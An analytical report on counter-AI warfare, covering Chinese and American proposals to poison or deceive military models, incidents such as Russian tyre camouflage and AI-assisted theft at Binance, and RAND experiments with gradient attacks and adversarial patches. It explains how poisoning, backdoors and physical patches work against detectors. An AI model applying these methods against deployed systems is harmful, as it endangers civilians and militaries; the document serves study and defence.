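According to the translator of *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, another PLA Daily article, most of the newspaper's readers are serving personnel, and its editors check its contents against military and party positions. Kang and Li's proposal is therefore one that the leadership is content for officers to read and discuss, but it is not an order. The newspaper prints many such proposals. *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?* (Takagi, 2025), by a Japanese colonel, reviews about 370 articles on military theory that PLA Daily published in 2023. Of these, 132 mentioned "intelligentization", the PLA's term for building its forces around AI. The main uses they proposed were military decisions (40 articles), unmanned weapons (27), influencing what people think and feel (14) and battlefield awareness (10). Attacking the enemy's AI was not among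 the main themes, but Takagi was sorting uses of AI and might have left it out for that reason.

English-language accounts also differ in emphasis, even when they describe the same article. Defense One concludes that the PLA treats an adversary's AI as a set of targets and "assigns work to hit each part". Morris and colleagues give Kang and Li a short paragraph in a summary of seven articles about data, and are struck most by how frank the series is about the PLA's own shortcomings, such as incompatible equipment and commanders who don't understand data. The main theme of *The People's Liberation Army's Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* (Wang, Lathrop and colleagues, 2026) is integration. Someone who reads only the Defense One account could easily overestimate how much attention the PLA gives to counter-AI.

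### System destruction

The PLA's wider theory of war is a better reason to take the proposal seriously. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, CSET, 2026) explains that Chinese doctrine treats information as the decisive element of modern war. The Pentagon believes China's main theory of how to fight is "system destruction warfare", which aims to paralyse an opponent by striking critical nodes such as communication networks, sensors and command systems. A related concept, multi-domain precision warfare, uses AI to find and strike those nodes.

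This makes an opponent's AI a natural target. If a force has 20 missile batteries that all receive their targets through a platform like Maven, destroying one battery leaves 19 in action, but disabling the platform leaves all 20 with few targets to fire at, at least until the staff return to older methods. A platform looks more like a critical node as a force runs more steps through it.

The doctrine means that Chinese planners are looking for points to attack in the kill chain, and would consider an AI platform even if nobody had written about counter-AI. It doesn't favour attacking the model over other targets in the chain. Cutting satellite links or bombing a headquarters would fit it equally well.

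The same reasoning applies to China's own forces. Probasco and colleagues note that the PLA wants decision-support systems partly to make up for perceived weaknesses in its officer corps. An army that adopts AI for this reason has less to fall back on when the AI fails.

### Decoys in the desert and doubts in the classroom

Defense One describes an example of counter-AI in training at Zhurihe, a training ground in the Gobi Desert. The Red Force commander spread decoy guns across the range, along with what he called "professional stand-ins", which imitated the signatures of units and troops. The Blue Force's sensors and AI-assisted targeting misidentified these as real, and Blue launched a heavy strike that gave away the positions of its own guns. When Blue began to move, the exercise controllers called a halt and revealed that it had already lost more than half of its fire units.

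The exercise shows that the PLA practises against AI-assisted targeting. It is much weaker evidence of how well the deception works, because the account doesn't separate the software's mistakes from those of Blue's soldiers, who might have fired at the same decoys without any AI. Both sides also belonged to the same military, so Red may have known more about Blue's sensors than it would about an American force's.

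Defense One cites other drills as signs that the PLA is putting its counter-AI ideas into action. In one, in August 2023, an air force drone regiment added "real and fake targets" to its training and made its pilots tell them apart. This was 21 months before Kang and Li's article, so the regiment cannot have been carrying out their proposal. The drill also taught pilots to recognise deception, not to use it. A 2024 Chinese study similarly describes how an underwater drone attacking a ship could detect and ignore acoustic decoys.

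Much of the PLA's teaching concerns errors in its own AI. In April 2025, PLA Daily warned that commanders could become dependent on technology and amplify biases in the training data. It suggested adding deception to simulations and running human-machine war games so that officers practise spotting and overruling bad advice. Later commentary proposed that instructors examine when and why officers overrode a faulty algorithm. The exercises also have to include good advice, because an officer who rejects every recommendation would gain nothing from the system.

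Other articles support this training. One, published on 31 December 2024, insisted that AI remain a "tool guided by human judgment" (The Star, *China’s military warns that AI cannot replace human decision-making on battlefield*, 2025). Another warned of models that alter facts to match their users' biases (Liu, *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*). An enemy could exploit such a model by feeding it evidence for what a commander already believes, much as the Allies did with German commanders before the Normandy landings.

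Takagi found in his review that Chinese theorists do recognise the weaknesses of AI, although some American experts had suggested that they overlook them. Writers in PLA Daily discussed contaminated data, camouflage that mixes true information with false, and the shortage of labelled examples from real battles. They remained enthusiastic about AI because they expected it to create new forms of warfare in which many of the old problems would no longer matter. Knowing these weaknesses helps in attack as well as defence, because an army that knows how its own models fail has some idea of how to make an enemy's fail.

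### What the PLA asks companies to build

Procurement records are a useful check on military theory, because a request for bids commits an organisation to spending. Probasco and colleagues collected more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published between January 2023 and December 2024. They used keyword searches and a language model to pick these out of a larger set of documents, and used the model to translate each request and extract the main details. They then read a large subset themselves, consulting the Chinese text. Their study covers command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting.

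None of the PLA requests they describe is for a way to poison a foreign model, plant a backdoor in one, copy one or compute adversarial examples against one. The closest are in electronic warfare, where the PLA wanted a library of algorithms for interfering with communications and AI tools to detect and disrupt satellite signals. It also wanted a cyber-defence platform that would deceive intruders and lure them into "honeypots", decoy systems where defenders can watch them. Several requests were for ways to detect an enemy's deception, including one for better recognition of camouflaged people and another for four separate models to detect deepfakes.

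The absence has several possible explanations. The collection contains no classified documents, and a programme to corrupt American models would presumably be secret. The authors largely left requests about robotics, autonomous vehicles, chips and satellites for later studies. Most of the projects were small, often with deadlines of three to six months, and the PLA seems to have aimed them at commercial firms outside the traditional arms industry. The authors also chose not to count requests by technique or task. Other researchers cannot easily check their interpretation, because the requests are no longer online and the study withholds references to individual documents.

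But secrecy cannot be the whole explanation, because the PLA openly asked for help with tracking satellites as possible targets, generating deepfakes, and simulating the psychological tricks that persuade people to reveal secrets. If it was willing to advertise for those, it might have advertised for some work on fooling image models too. Most likely, the PLA was not widely seeking attacks on AI models from commercial firms in 2023 and 2024. Its own institutes and China's intelligence services could still have been working on them. Even if there had been a request, it would show only what the PLA wanted, since the study doesn't identify which proposals led to working systems.

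Chinese companies sell equipment that would suit the first part of Kang and Li's plan. Defense One lists Huaqin Technology's camouflage against radar, infrared and visual sensors, and JX Gauss's inflatable, full-size decoys of radar vehicles with remote-controlled moving parts. Chengdu M&S Electronics offers devices that generate false radar targets. Armies bought nets and decoys long before they had AI, so the sale of these products is weak evidence of a new kind of warfare. RealAI's RealSafe software is more ambiguous. It automatically builds test cases that try to fool a model, which the model's owner can use to find weaknesses and an attacker could use for practice.

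### American proposals

American writers have proposed much the same thing. Major Aaron Conti, a US Army lawyer, argues in the Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) that the United States should secretly corrupt the training data of rivals' military AI, including in peacetime. A Chinese or Russian drone might then fail to recognise American vehicles in a war. Conti thinks using a compromised engineer inside the rival's programme is the method most likely to succeed, but also the hardest and riskiest. The alternatives are backdoors and small distortions that accumulate.

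The legal argument rests on Title 50 of the US Code, which covers war and national defence. It defines covert action as activity meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad without the American government openly acknowledging its role. Such action requires a formal finding by the president and notice to Congress. Conti adds that a Pentagon manual allows intelligence units to access and exploit foreign military technology under proper authority, and that special operations doctrine already provides for "preparation of the environment", or secret work that makes a later operation easier. The precedent for cooperation between agencies is the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's compound, in which the military supported an operation under Title 50.

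This establishes who in Washington could approve such an operation, but not whether the operation would violate another state's sovereignty under international law. Conti also acknowledges that the manual defines no specific cyber techniques, so reading it to permit sabotage as well as spying is a stretch that relies heavily on what it leaves out.

A harder problem is the harm a poisoned model may do when it is used. Conti proposes following the main principles of the law of armed conflict even where they don't strictly apply, by corrupting only military systems and avoiding excessive harm to civilians. But a model that mistakes American tanks for lorries may also mistake lorries for tanks. Conti accepts that poisoning could lead to physical destruction, and that the rival might blame the United States for civilian deaths. The proposed safeguard is a trigger that works only in clearly defined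 military situations. An attacker would struggle to guarantee this, because the effects of poisoning are hard to confirm and the rival may move the model to a different weapon.

Conti also thinks a rival might keep using a model after its performance declined, and counts the decline as a gain for the United States. Continued use would be the worst outcome for civilians near the front, because an unreliable targeting system would still be choosing targets.

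Conti also discusses at length the objection that such attacks invite retaliation. American forces are particularly exposed because they rely on open-source, commercial and foreign data. Conti replies that rivals are already developing these attacks, so the United States should prepare both to carry them out and to resist them. The rivals' work is a reason to improve defences in any case, but a weaker reason to attack first, particularly if the attacker has more to lose from an exchange.

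The essay is the opinion of one officer, Conti, who wrote it as a graduate student. It carries a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily reflect the position of the Army or the Pentagon. It has less official standing than an article vetted by the editors of PLA Daily, and neither text is evidence that a programme is under way.

Conti is not alone. C4ISRNET's *US must develop measures to counter Chinese artificial intelligence* (2025), an opinion article, calls for an American doctrine of "AI counter measures" with four parts: polluting language models, exploiting the biases of enemy leaders, attacking computer hardware with radio-frequency weapons, and finding flaws using Conway's Law, the observation that organisations build systems that mirror their own structure. For example, if two Chinese departments rarely talk to each other, the connection between their software may be a good place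 to look for mistakes. Probasco and colleagues recommend that Washington invest in deception and "counter sensing" against China's improving surveillance. This is also counter-AI, although they present it as a response to Chinese capabilities.

At least one American official has spoken in similar terms. Breaking Defense's *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019) quotes Nick Wager of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency describing the weaknesses of autonomous systems as "as much opportunity as that is vulnerability". He thought the United States was good at this kind of contest and could be better than its adversaries. His remark shows that the Pentagon had noticed the offensive possibilities by 2019, but not that it had a policy of poisoning foreign models.

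### Taiwan, Russia and the NATO allies

Taiwan's interest in counter-AI comes from fear that China will find its forces. *A Study of the Transformation in PLA Wargaming*, by 張 in a Taiwanese navy journal, warns that Chinese decision systems could work out where Taiwan has hidden its forces and predict its unconventional tactics. It proposes that the navy develop ways to mislead those systems with polluted data and tactical deception. This fits the expectation that attacks on AI will appeal to weaker states. The proposal is meant to help Taiwan survive rather than to support a surprise attack, and its technical methods are the same ones Kang and Li recommend.

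Conti names Russia alongside China as a country that is building defences against poisoning, but describes no Russian doctrine, exercise or purchase. RAND's study for the UK Foreign Office and Kunertova's work with NATO's Office of the Chief Scientist are research and advice, so neither shows whether Britain or other NATO governments plan to corrupt anyone's models. Discussion of an attack in Chinese newspapers is weak evidence about whether any of these governments is preparing the same attack in private.

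## What has been seen in war and espionage

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public confirmation that any state has used a computed adversarial example or data poisoning against a military model in service. States have disguised aircraft in ways that can confuse image recognition, hit data centres with drones, and robbed a company with the help of its own AI tool. Many of the best-documented incidents involve civilian systems, and in several of them AI was not the target.

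### Tyres on bombers

In autumn 2023, observers noticed that Russia was laying tyres on the wings of Tu-95 and Tu-160 bombers at Engels-2, an air base about 300 miles from the Ukrainian border. Ukrainian drones had attacked the base many times, and some people thought the tyres were a crude shield against explosions. An early report, The War Zone's *Russia Really Is Using Tires To Protect Its Bombers From Attack*, suggested they might break up the aircraft's infrared outline and confuse cruise missiles that match images to find their targets, but called their effectiveness unknown.

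The timing supports the second explanation. Ukraine had received Storm Shadow and SCALP-EG cruise missiles, which use infrared cameras to find the target in the last stage of flight, and had begun firing a version of its own Neptune missile that reportedly works similarly. These missiles compare the camera image with a stored library of targets. Radio jamming doesn't affect this process, so changing the target's appearance is one of the few cheap defences.

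A year later, The War Zone's *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers* reported that the US military had confirmed this explanation. The evidence is weaker than the headline suggests, because it comes from remarks by Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, at a round table recorded in CSIS's *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*. Moore said that many computer-vision models struggle to recognise a plane from above once there are tyres on its wings. She called this a "classic unclassified example", and in that passage she didn't mention Russia, a particular weapon or a failed attack. An official who works with such models therefore thinks the trick can work, and it is reasonable to infer that Russia had the same idea, but nobody has shown publicly that the tyres ever saved a bomber.

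It is also unclear whether the trick counts as an attack on AI. A missile's seeker can compare a camera image with a stored picture by fixed rules, without machine learning, and if the tyres defeated only that kind of seeker, they were camouflage. If they defeated a trained model, they would be an evasion attack, but not an adversarial example, since there is no sign that anyone computed where to put them.

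Moore's main concern was how quickly the defender could respond. She wanted soldiers to be able to label new pictures themselves and retrain the model as soon as the enemy changed an aircraft's appearance. If that took six months, she said, the enemy could put something else on the wings the next day and break the model again. At the same event, Gregory Allen of CSIS passed on a colleague's view that models used in Ukraine have to change every week because Russian tactics do. If a disguise changed weekly, a model updated twice a year would face about 26 versions of it between updates.

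The War Zone describes other Russian disguises: silhouettes of bombers painted on the tarmac at Engels-2, at least one fake submarine at a naval base, and new paint schemes on warships of the Black Sea fleet. It also says Ukraine has used more physical decoys than Russia. Most of these disguises and decoys would also deceive a pilot or a satellite image analyst, so they are poor evidence that either side was trying to fool a model. Decoys may need to become more elaborate as recognition improves. General David Allvin, then the US Air Force's chief of staff, warned in 2024 that an inflatable F-35 would no longer be enough, and that a convincing decoy would have to imitate an aircraft's signature and the normal activity around it.

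Operation Spider's Web came close to testing the tyres on Russian aircraft. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service launched 117 small drones from trucks parked near Russian air bases. *We Analyzed New Drone Footage of Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web* (The Moscow Times, 2025) examines the service's footage, which shows drones reaching bombers with tyre-covered wings at Olenya. At Ivanovo, drones landed on the radar domes of two A-50 surveillance planes, one with tyres on its wings and the other with what looked like sandbags.

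The tyres evidently didn't protect those aircraft, but people were flying the drones, and a pilot can recognise a bomber under a layer of tyres. According to CSIS's *How Ukraine’s Operation “Spider’s Web” Redefines Asymmetric Warfare*, operators outside Russia steered the drones over Russian mobile phone networks. AI probably helped to pick out weak points such as fuel tanks, but there is no public confirmation that any drone completed an attack by itself. The security service also chose which footage to release, and had reason to leave out any drone that lost its target.

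Ukrainian teams studied the same types of aircraft in a museum, and CSIS thinks they probably trained the recognition software on those aircraft. If the museum aircraft had bare wings, a model trained only on them would have been poorly prepared to recognise aircraft with tyres on their wings. That weakness would have made little difference with a pilot in control.

### Captured drones

An enemy can study a drone that crashes intact. In June 2025, Ukraine's military intelligence agency published details of the V2U, a Russian attack drone that it said could use AI to find and select targets. The agency identified the onboard computer as a Chinese-made unit built around an Nvidia Jetson Orin processor. Nvidia sells these processors for robots and other machines that have to run models without a data connection.

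This was a military system, and investigators wanted to understand its AI, among other things. But the published details fall well short of an attack on that AI. An engineer who knows the processor can work out roughly how large a model the drone can run and how fast, but can't get the weights from that information. The weights may be encrypted or lost in the crash. Ukraine didn't report recovering them or using them to design camouflage. If it did either, it had good reason to keep quiet, because Russia could have replaced the model once it found out.

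Ukraine takes the same risk seriously with its own equipment. In Spider's Web, the trucks that launched the drones blew up after the drones had taken off. CSIS interprets this as a way to stop Russia from analysing or copying the technology. The explosions kept Russia from studying the launchers, but not from studying any drone that landed on an airfield and failed to explode.

### Drone strikes on Gulf data centres

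The clearest physical attack on computing came at the start of the 2026 war with Iran. Amazon said that on 1 March drones hit two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and a strike near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. The company reported structural damage, power loss and water damage from fighting the fires. Its cloud customers, including banks and payment companies, had outages.

Fars, an Iranian news agency close to the Revolutionary Guards, linked the attack in Bahrain to the supposed role of such sites in supporting the enemy's military and intelligence work. This is one side's account of the motive. The American armed forces buy computing from Amazon, but they may not have been using these buildings, because a cloud company can run a customer's work in many places. Public accounts don't identify a military AI model that ran at any of the three sites or stopped when they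 were hit.

The strikes should therefore count as attacks on civilian infrastructure with an alleged military purpose. They resemble the "hard kill" against computing power described in Chinese military writing, and they show that a state can disable commercial data centres with drones. They did not deceive or corrupt any model, but for a model that depended on one of these data centres, the result would have been the same as a successful attack on availability.

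Kunertova's experts consider computing power the least vulnerable component of military AI. This view holds better for computing that is far from the front or spread across many sites, because an enemy's drones can easily damage a data centre within their range.

### Attacks on civilian AI

The Pravda network is a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a non-profit that studies disinformation, estimated that the network published at least 3.6 million articles in a year. Few people read the sites, so researchers suspected that the articles were meant to be picked up by software that collects text for chatbots. They called this "LLM grooming", after the large language models behind chatbots.

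Two tests in 2025 measured the effect and got very different results. NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the claims in 33 per cent of their answers. Researchers from the universities of Manchester and Bern tested four chatbots for the Harvard Kennedy School's *Misinformation Review*. Only 5 per cent of the answers repeated disinformation, and 8 per cent referred to Pravda sites, often to point out that the claims were false.

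The choice of questions probably explains much of the difference. NewsGuard started from claims the network was known to promote, and some of its prompts assumed the claim was true or asked for an article repeating it. The university researchers concluded that Pravda sites appeared mainly when a question was so obscure that reliable sources hadn't covered it, a gap they called a data void.

Some chatbots did fail, but it isn't clear that poisoning was the reason. A chatbot that searches the web can find a Pravda article and repeat it without having learned anything false during training. The owner can fix this by blocking the sites from search results, whereas removing a falsehood from the weights may require retraining. Nor has anyone shown that the network's operators planned this effect, as they might simply have wanted to fill search engines with links. For military systems, the lesson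 about data voids is the most useful, because there may be few reliable pages about an unfamiliar militia or a minor port to outweigh planted ones.

In the cases of mass querying, the AI model itself was certainly the target. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used its models' answers to train a competitor. In February 2026, Anthropic made a more detailed accusation against DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to exchange more than 16 million messages with Claude. That averages fewer than 700 messages per account, which helps explain why the copying would be hard to distinguish from ordinary heavy use.

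This is model extraction, which the industry usually calls distillation. The model answered questions as it was built to do. The accusers have the account records, so they are well placed to know what happened, but they also compete with the companies they accuse. The accusations are against firms and don't establish that the Chinese government ordered the copying.

Such copying could still be relevant to war. Maven has used Claude, so a foreign company that imitated Claude would have imitated one part of a military platform, but it would not have the classified data, the instructions or the other software around the model. An army that wanted to test attacks would also need a copy that made the same mistakes as the original, while a company that wants a better chatbot only needs one that gives equally good answers.

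In the most costly incident, intruders stole about $6.34 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Binance on 29 October 2026. Help Net Security's *Fake job interview opened the door to $6.34 billion Binance heist* (2026) traces the theft to June, when an engineer looking for an AI coding tool installed doctored software. Binance replaced the computer and the passwords, but the intruders had already learned the engineer's role and the names of colleagues. In September they offered another engineer a fake job, held two interviews, and set a coding test that infected a company computer.

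On 20 October the attackers used that computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take control of two more engineers' machines, including the replacement for the one infected in June. Through one of these machines they gained permission to install software on Binance's systems, and nine days later they used that permission to reach the service that authorises payments. Binance's partners helped freeze nearly $3 billion of the money within a day.

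The FBI blamed North Korea on 31 October. Two cryptocurrency-tracing firms, TRM Labs and Chainalysis, had already named the same North Korean group, TraderTraitor, according to Help Net Security's *FBI pins $6.3 billion Binance crypto heist on North Korea* (2026). North Korea denies it. The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026) reports that Kim Jong-un's sister called the accusation a "grave political provocation".

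The thieves in this attack wanted money, and AI was a means of getting it. Public information doesn't show whether a model failed. HeadTopics' *Binance reports $9 billion North Korea hack involving fake job interviews* notes that Binance didn't specify what the tool was or how it helped the thieves take over the laptops. They might have tricked a language model with hidden instructions. They might equally have logged in as the engineer whose computer was infected and asked the tool to do something it was allowed to do for any employee, in which case the model would have worked correctly.

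Either possibility would worry a military that gives AI tools access to its networks. An intruder who takes over one clerk's computer normally gets that clerk's permissions. If the clerk can give orders to an AI tool with wider permissions, the intruder may get those as well. Limiting what the tool can do would help in both cases, whichever one occurred at Binance.

### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, the United States nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of a false intelligence report. Lillis and Cohen (2026) first reported the incident for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. Other outlets repeated their story, so all the press accounts rest on the same four anonymous sources. The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) notes that Central Command didn't immediately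 respond to a request for comment.

Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* gives the fullest summary of an incident that one source said "almost started a war". An analyst at Special Operations Command entered intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The system combined open sources with classified intercepts and wrongly identified the cargo as components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to format the finding as an official intelligence report, and sent it out. Armed personnel were preparing to board and aircraft were in the air when officials looked at the report more closely and called off the operation.

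None of these accounts suggests that an enemy was involved. The model failed in military use without an attack. It isn't known whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government one, or what the ship was really carrying.

The incident suggests what a planted falsehood could achieve. A single wrong identification got past an analyst, ended up in a document that looked reliable, and set aircraft in motion. The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first, because it removed signs that might have made a reader suspicious, such as odd phrasing or an unusual layout. US officials told CNN there was no single set of rules for checking AI-generated information before it is used in operations.

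A forged manifest might have been harder to catch. When officials compared the report with the underlying intelligence, they could see that the chatbot had misread it. If the manifest had been forged, the chatbot could have summarised it correctly, and the same comparison would have found nothing wrong. Only independent evidence about the cargo would have exposed the forgery. A forger would not need to attack the model, and forged documents could also mislead an analyst working without a chatbot.

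Such an attack would also be very difficult. The attacker would have to place the false information where an American analyst would find it, make it consistent with intercepts it couldn't see, and hope that nobody checked in time. A state trying to cause such a crisis would also have less control over the outcome than one trying to hide a tank. A third country that wants conflict between the United States and China could gain the most.

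### Is there a confirmed case?

The incidents compare as follows.

| Incident | Kind of target | Was AI the target? | Did a model fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tyres on Russian bombers | Military | Possibly | Not known |
| Study of the V2U drone | Military | Yes, for study | None reported |
| Gulf data centres | Civilian, with alleged military use | Not shown | Outages from physical damage |
| Pravda network | Civilian | Suspected | Yes, in some tests |
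| Mass querying of American models | Civilian | Yes | No |
| Binance theft | Civilian | No, money was | Not known |
| Chinese ship | Military | No attack known | Yes |

No row records a state deliberately attacking a military model and demonstrably making it fail. The tyres come closest, but the evidence includes neither a Russian statement of intent nor a case of a weapon missing its target.

The simplest explanation for the absence of public cases is secrecy. Attackers want to keep their exploits usable, and a victim who admits to being fooled encourages more attempts. Suppose that states have made *k* such attacks and that each independently has a chance *d* of becoming public. The probability that none has become public is then (1 − *d*)^*k*. With 20 attacks and a 5 per cent chance of exposure for each, that probability is 36 per cent, so a lack of public cases would be unsurprising.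 At a 20 per cent chance of exposure, it is about 1 per cent for 20 attacks and 51 per cent for three. These numbers are illustrative, but they suggest that a lack of public cases is decent evidence against frequent attacks that are easy to expose, and very weak evidence against a few that are well hidden.

The chance of exposure probably varies widely. The story of the Chinese ship embarrassed the military but still reached CNN within months, because many people had seen an operation begin and then stop. If a model overlooks one tank, nobody has a comparable event to report.

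Another explanation is that victims have mistaken attacks for faults. Officials examined the report on the ship because they were about to board a foreign vessel. Few people would investigate an ordinary missed detection so carefully. If misdiagnosis were common, military records should contain clusters of failures that engineers couldn't explain, perhaps in one region or involving one type of vehicle. Armed forces publish hardly any error rates for their models, so outsiders can't look for such clusters.

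Attacks may also be rare because there have been few suitable targets. The drones in Spider's Web had human pilots, and an analyst using Maven can still reject a label. When a person makes the final identification, a pattern that fools only the model achieves less. If so, attacks should become more common as more weapons choose their targets alone, as drones such as the V2U already do.

The most directly supported explanation is that states have found cheaper substitutes. Russia used tyres and paint, Iran used drones, and the thieves at Binance used a fake job interview. None of these methods required computing an adversarial example or corrupting a training set. This fits Zhang and colleagues' view of such methods. It doesn't rule out the other explanations, though, because a state that uses cheap methods on the battlefield may still have an expensive secret operation inside a contractor's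 network.

The weight each explanation deserves depends on the attack. Evasion happens in view of the enemy's cameras, and observers found the tyres soon after Russia laid them. If armies were covering many vehicles with computed patterns, photographs of them would probably have appeared by now. An outsider might mistake a computed pattern for unusual camouflage, so photographs alone wouldn't be conclusive, but cheap substitutes and a shortage of suitable targets are probably the main reasons for the lack of reported evasion. Poisoning leaves nothing to photograph, and a state could have corrupted a rival's training data years ago without the rival or the public knowing, so the lack of a confirmed case is little evidence that it hasn't happened.

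To confirm an evasion attack, investigators would need the pattern and the model, and would have to show that the model recognises the vehicle only when the pattern is absent. To confirm poisoning, they would need to find altered training records, trace them to a foreign service, and retrain the model without them to see whether the fault disappears. Usually only the model's owner can run these tests, and the owner often has good reasons not to publish the results.

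## Experiments on deceiving military sensors

In a war, outsiders rarely learn which pattern an army used or which model it faced, but researchers who build both can measure the pattern's effect on the model. The most detailed public test is still the RAND study that Zhang and colleagues published in December 2022.

In the scenario, American forces search for one valuable enemy asset using cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. People can examine only a small share of the incoming data, so AI screens it first and analysts review what it flags. The enemy can hide the asset so that the AI flags nothing, or set out decoys so that it flags too much. Zhang and colleagues tested only hiding. In this set-up, analysts don't look at footage in which the model found nothing, so an attacker who hides the asset from the model doesn't also have to hide it from them.

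### What knowledge of the model is worth

To measure the value of intelligence about a model, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of about 60,000 tiny colour pictures in ten categories such as cars, dogs and ships. The network labelled 73 per cent of unaltered pictures correctly. They attacked it with the fast gradient sign method, which shifts every pixel by the same small amount, up or down, in whichever direction raises the loss. The shift is *δ* = *ε* × sign(∇*L*), where *ε* is its size and ∇*L* is the slope of the loss with respect to each pixel. An attacker without the weights has to calculate the slopes on a substitute model and rely on the altered pictures also fooling the target.

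| What the attacker knows | Accuracy after the attack |
|---|---|
| Everything, including the weights | 8% |
| Training data and design | 10% |
| Design only | 15% |
| Training data only | 16% |
| None of these | 18% |

Random guessing among ten categories would be right 10 per cent of the time, so even the attacker who knew nothing left the model barely useful. The attacker with full knowledge lowered accuracy by only ten percentage points more.

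The test probably understates how much espionage would help an attacker against a military model. The attacker without inside knowledge trained a substitute model on pictures much like the target's, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that this similarity may explain why the attack worked so well. When they blurred the substitute's training pictures to imitate an army with different cameras, the attack reduced the target's accuracy to 20 per cent instead of 18. Real footage from two armies could differ far more than that. The attacker in the test could also alter every pixel of an image, which a tank crew could not do.

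### A Jeep in the Mojave Desert

For a more practical test, the team drove a Jeep around a desert property in California while a drone filmed it. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives the technical details. The team used adversarial patches, patterns computed to disrupt a model's output wherever they appear in a scene. The patches targeted object detectors, models that draw a labeled box around each object they find. The team trained one detector on satellite images, one on aerial photographs of cars and one on drone pictures of a Humvee, and gave the attacker full knowledge of all three.

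Zhang and colleagues pasted the patches into test images digitally before printing any, and report that this reduced detection nearly to zero. They measured mean average precision, which rewards boxes in the right place with the right label and penalises false ones. The larger patches cut it from 45 per cent to about zero for the aerial-car model, and from 71 to 2 per cent for the Humvee model. Average recall, roughly the share of real objects that a detector finds, fell from 62 to 1 per cent for the aerial-car model, so the patches did hide the cars. However, it fell only from 77 to 73 per cent for the Humvee model. That detector apparently still found the Humvee but also drew many false boxes, which would waste an analyst's time without hiding the vehicle.

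In the field, the team fixed patches 4 feet (1.2 metres) square to the Jeep and laid others along its route. The drone shot 22 videos, mostly from 400 feet (about 120 metres), in bright sun, with dust and trees sometimes obscuring the vehicle. Zhang and colleagues report that the patches disrupted detection from about 100 feet but stopped working above that, while Hartnett and colleagues could not find "a single frame in which the patches worked as intended". The two accounts differ less than they seem to, because the disruption at 100 feet consisted of the detector drawing two boxes on parts of the Jeep instead of one around the whole. The attack did not hide the Jeep at any height, since an analyst who sees two boxes still knows that something is there.

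The most likely reason is that the printed patches were too small. One digital patch was 160 pixels wide in satellite images where each pixel covers 30 centimetres of ground, so it corresponded to a patch 48 metres wide. The printed version was about 40 times smaller and would cover only about four pixels in each direction in a satellite image, too few to show the pattern. When the team photographed printed patches close up with a phone, the detector drew false boxes on them again, so printing had not ruined them. In another digital test, shrinking a working patch to 89.5 per cent of its size cancelled its effect completely. Zhang and colleagues conclude that an army might have to paint patches the size of football fields, which would suit only targets that seldom move.

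The attackers' methods may explain some of the failure. Hartnett and colleagues tried one attack technique and designed only one patch to handle changes in size, though that patch did no better than the rest. The detectors were also weak. The satellite model scored 5 per cent on its own test images, while the winner of a public competition on the same data scored 28 per cent. The trial is good evidence that a patch that works on a screen can fail outdoors, but weaker evidence about what a well-funded laboratory could build.

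### One detection every 3.3 seconds

Zhang and colleagues argue that even a nearly perfect patch would not hide a moving vehicle from video. If the patch works on 99 per cent of frames and the camera records 30 frames a second, the detector still finds the vehicle in 30 × 0.01 = 0.3 frames a second, or once every 3.3 seconds on average. They think a good tracking program could follow the vehicle from these detections.

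This assumes that errors in different frames are uncorrelated, as an endnote states. But successive frames show nearly the same scene from nearly the same angle, so a patch that works in one frame will probably work in the next. In a simple model, each result, hidden or exposed, lasts for *m* frames before a new random draw, and the average wait between exposures becomes *m* / (30 × 0.01) seconds. The table applies this model to a vehicle that needs one minute to cross open ground. The durations are illustrative.

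| How long each result lasts | Average wait between exposures | Chance of crossing undetected |
|---|---|---|
| One frame | 3.3 seconds | About 1 in 70 million |
| One second | 100 seconds | 55% |
| Ten seconds | 17 minutes | 94% |
| The whole minute | 100 minutes | 99% |

The patch fails on 1 per cent of frames in every row, but the crossing ranges from hopeless to nearly safe. How long errors persist therefore matters as much as how often the patch works.

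The defender's tracking rule matters too. To avoid chasing false alarms, a program might ignore any object that appears in only one frame. Even if errors are independent, which favours the defender, two detections in a row happen about 30 × 0.01² = 0.003 times a second, or once every five and a half minutes, so the vehicle could usually cross within a minute without being tracked. If errors persist from one frame to the next, the vehicle is exposed less often, but each exposure lasts long enough to track.

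Evidence from real cars suggests that errors persist from one video frame to the next. Du, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, filmed cars with printed patches on their roofs. In a car park, the detector's average score fell to 21 per cent of its usual level for a blue car in the shade, but only to 75 per cent for a white car in the sun. A car's colour and lighting change little between frames at 30 frames a second, so the claim about 3.3 seconds is best read as a limiting case.

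### Radar images and recorded speech

Synthetic aperture radar builds an image from the echoes it collects while moving past a scene. It works at night and through vegetation. Only trained analysts can interpret the images reliably, so armed forces have a strong reason to automate this. Zhang and colleagues trained a detector on radar images of ten types of military vehicle set into larger landscapes. They then simulated corner reflectors, which are metal plates joined at right angles that send a radar pulse straight back. A reflector one foot wide can produce a radar cross-section of 500 square metres, enough to obscure nearby objects.

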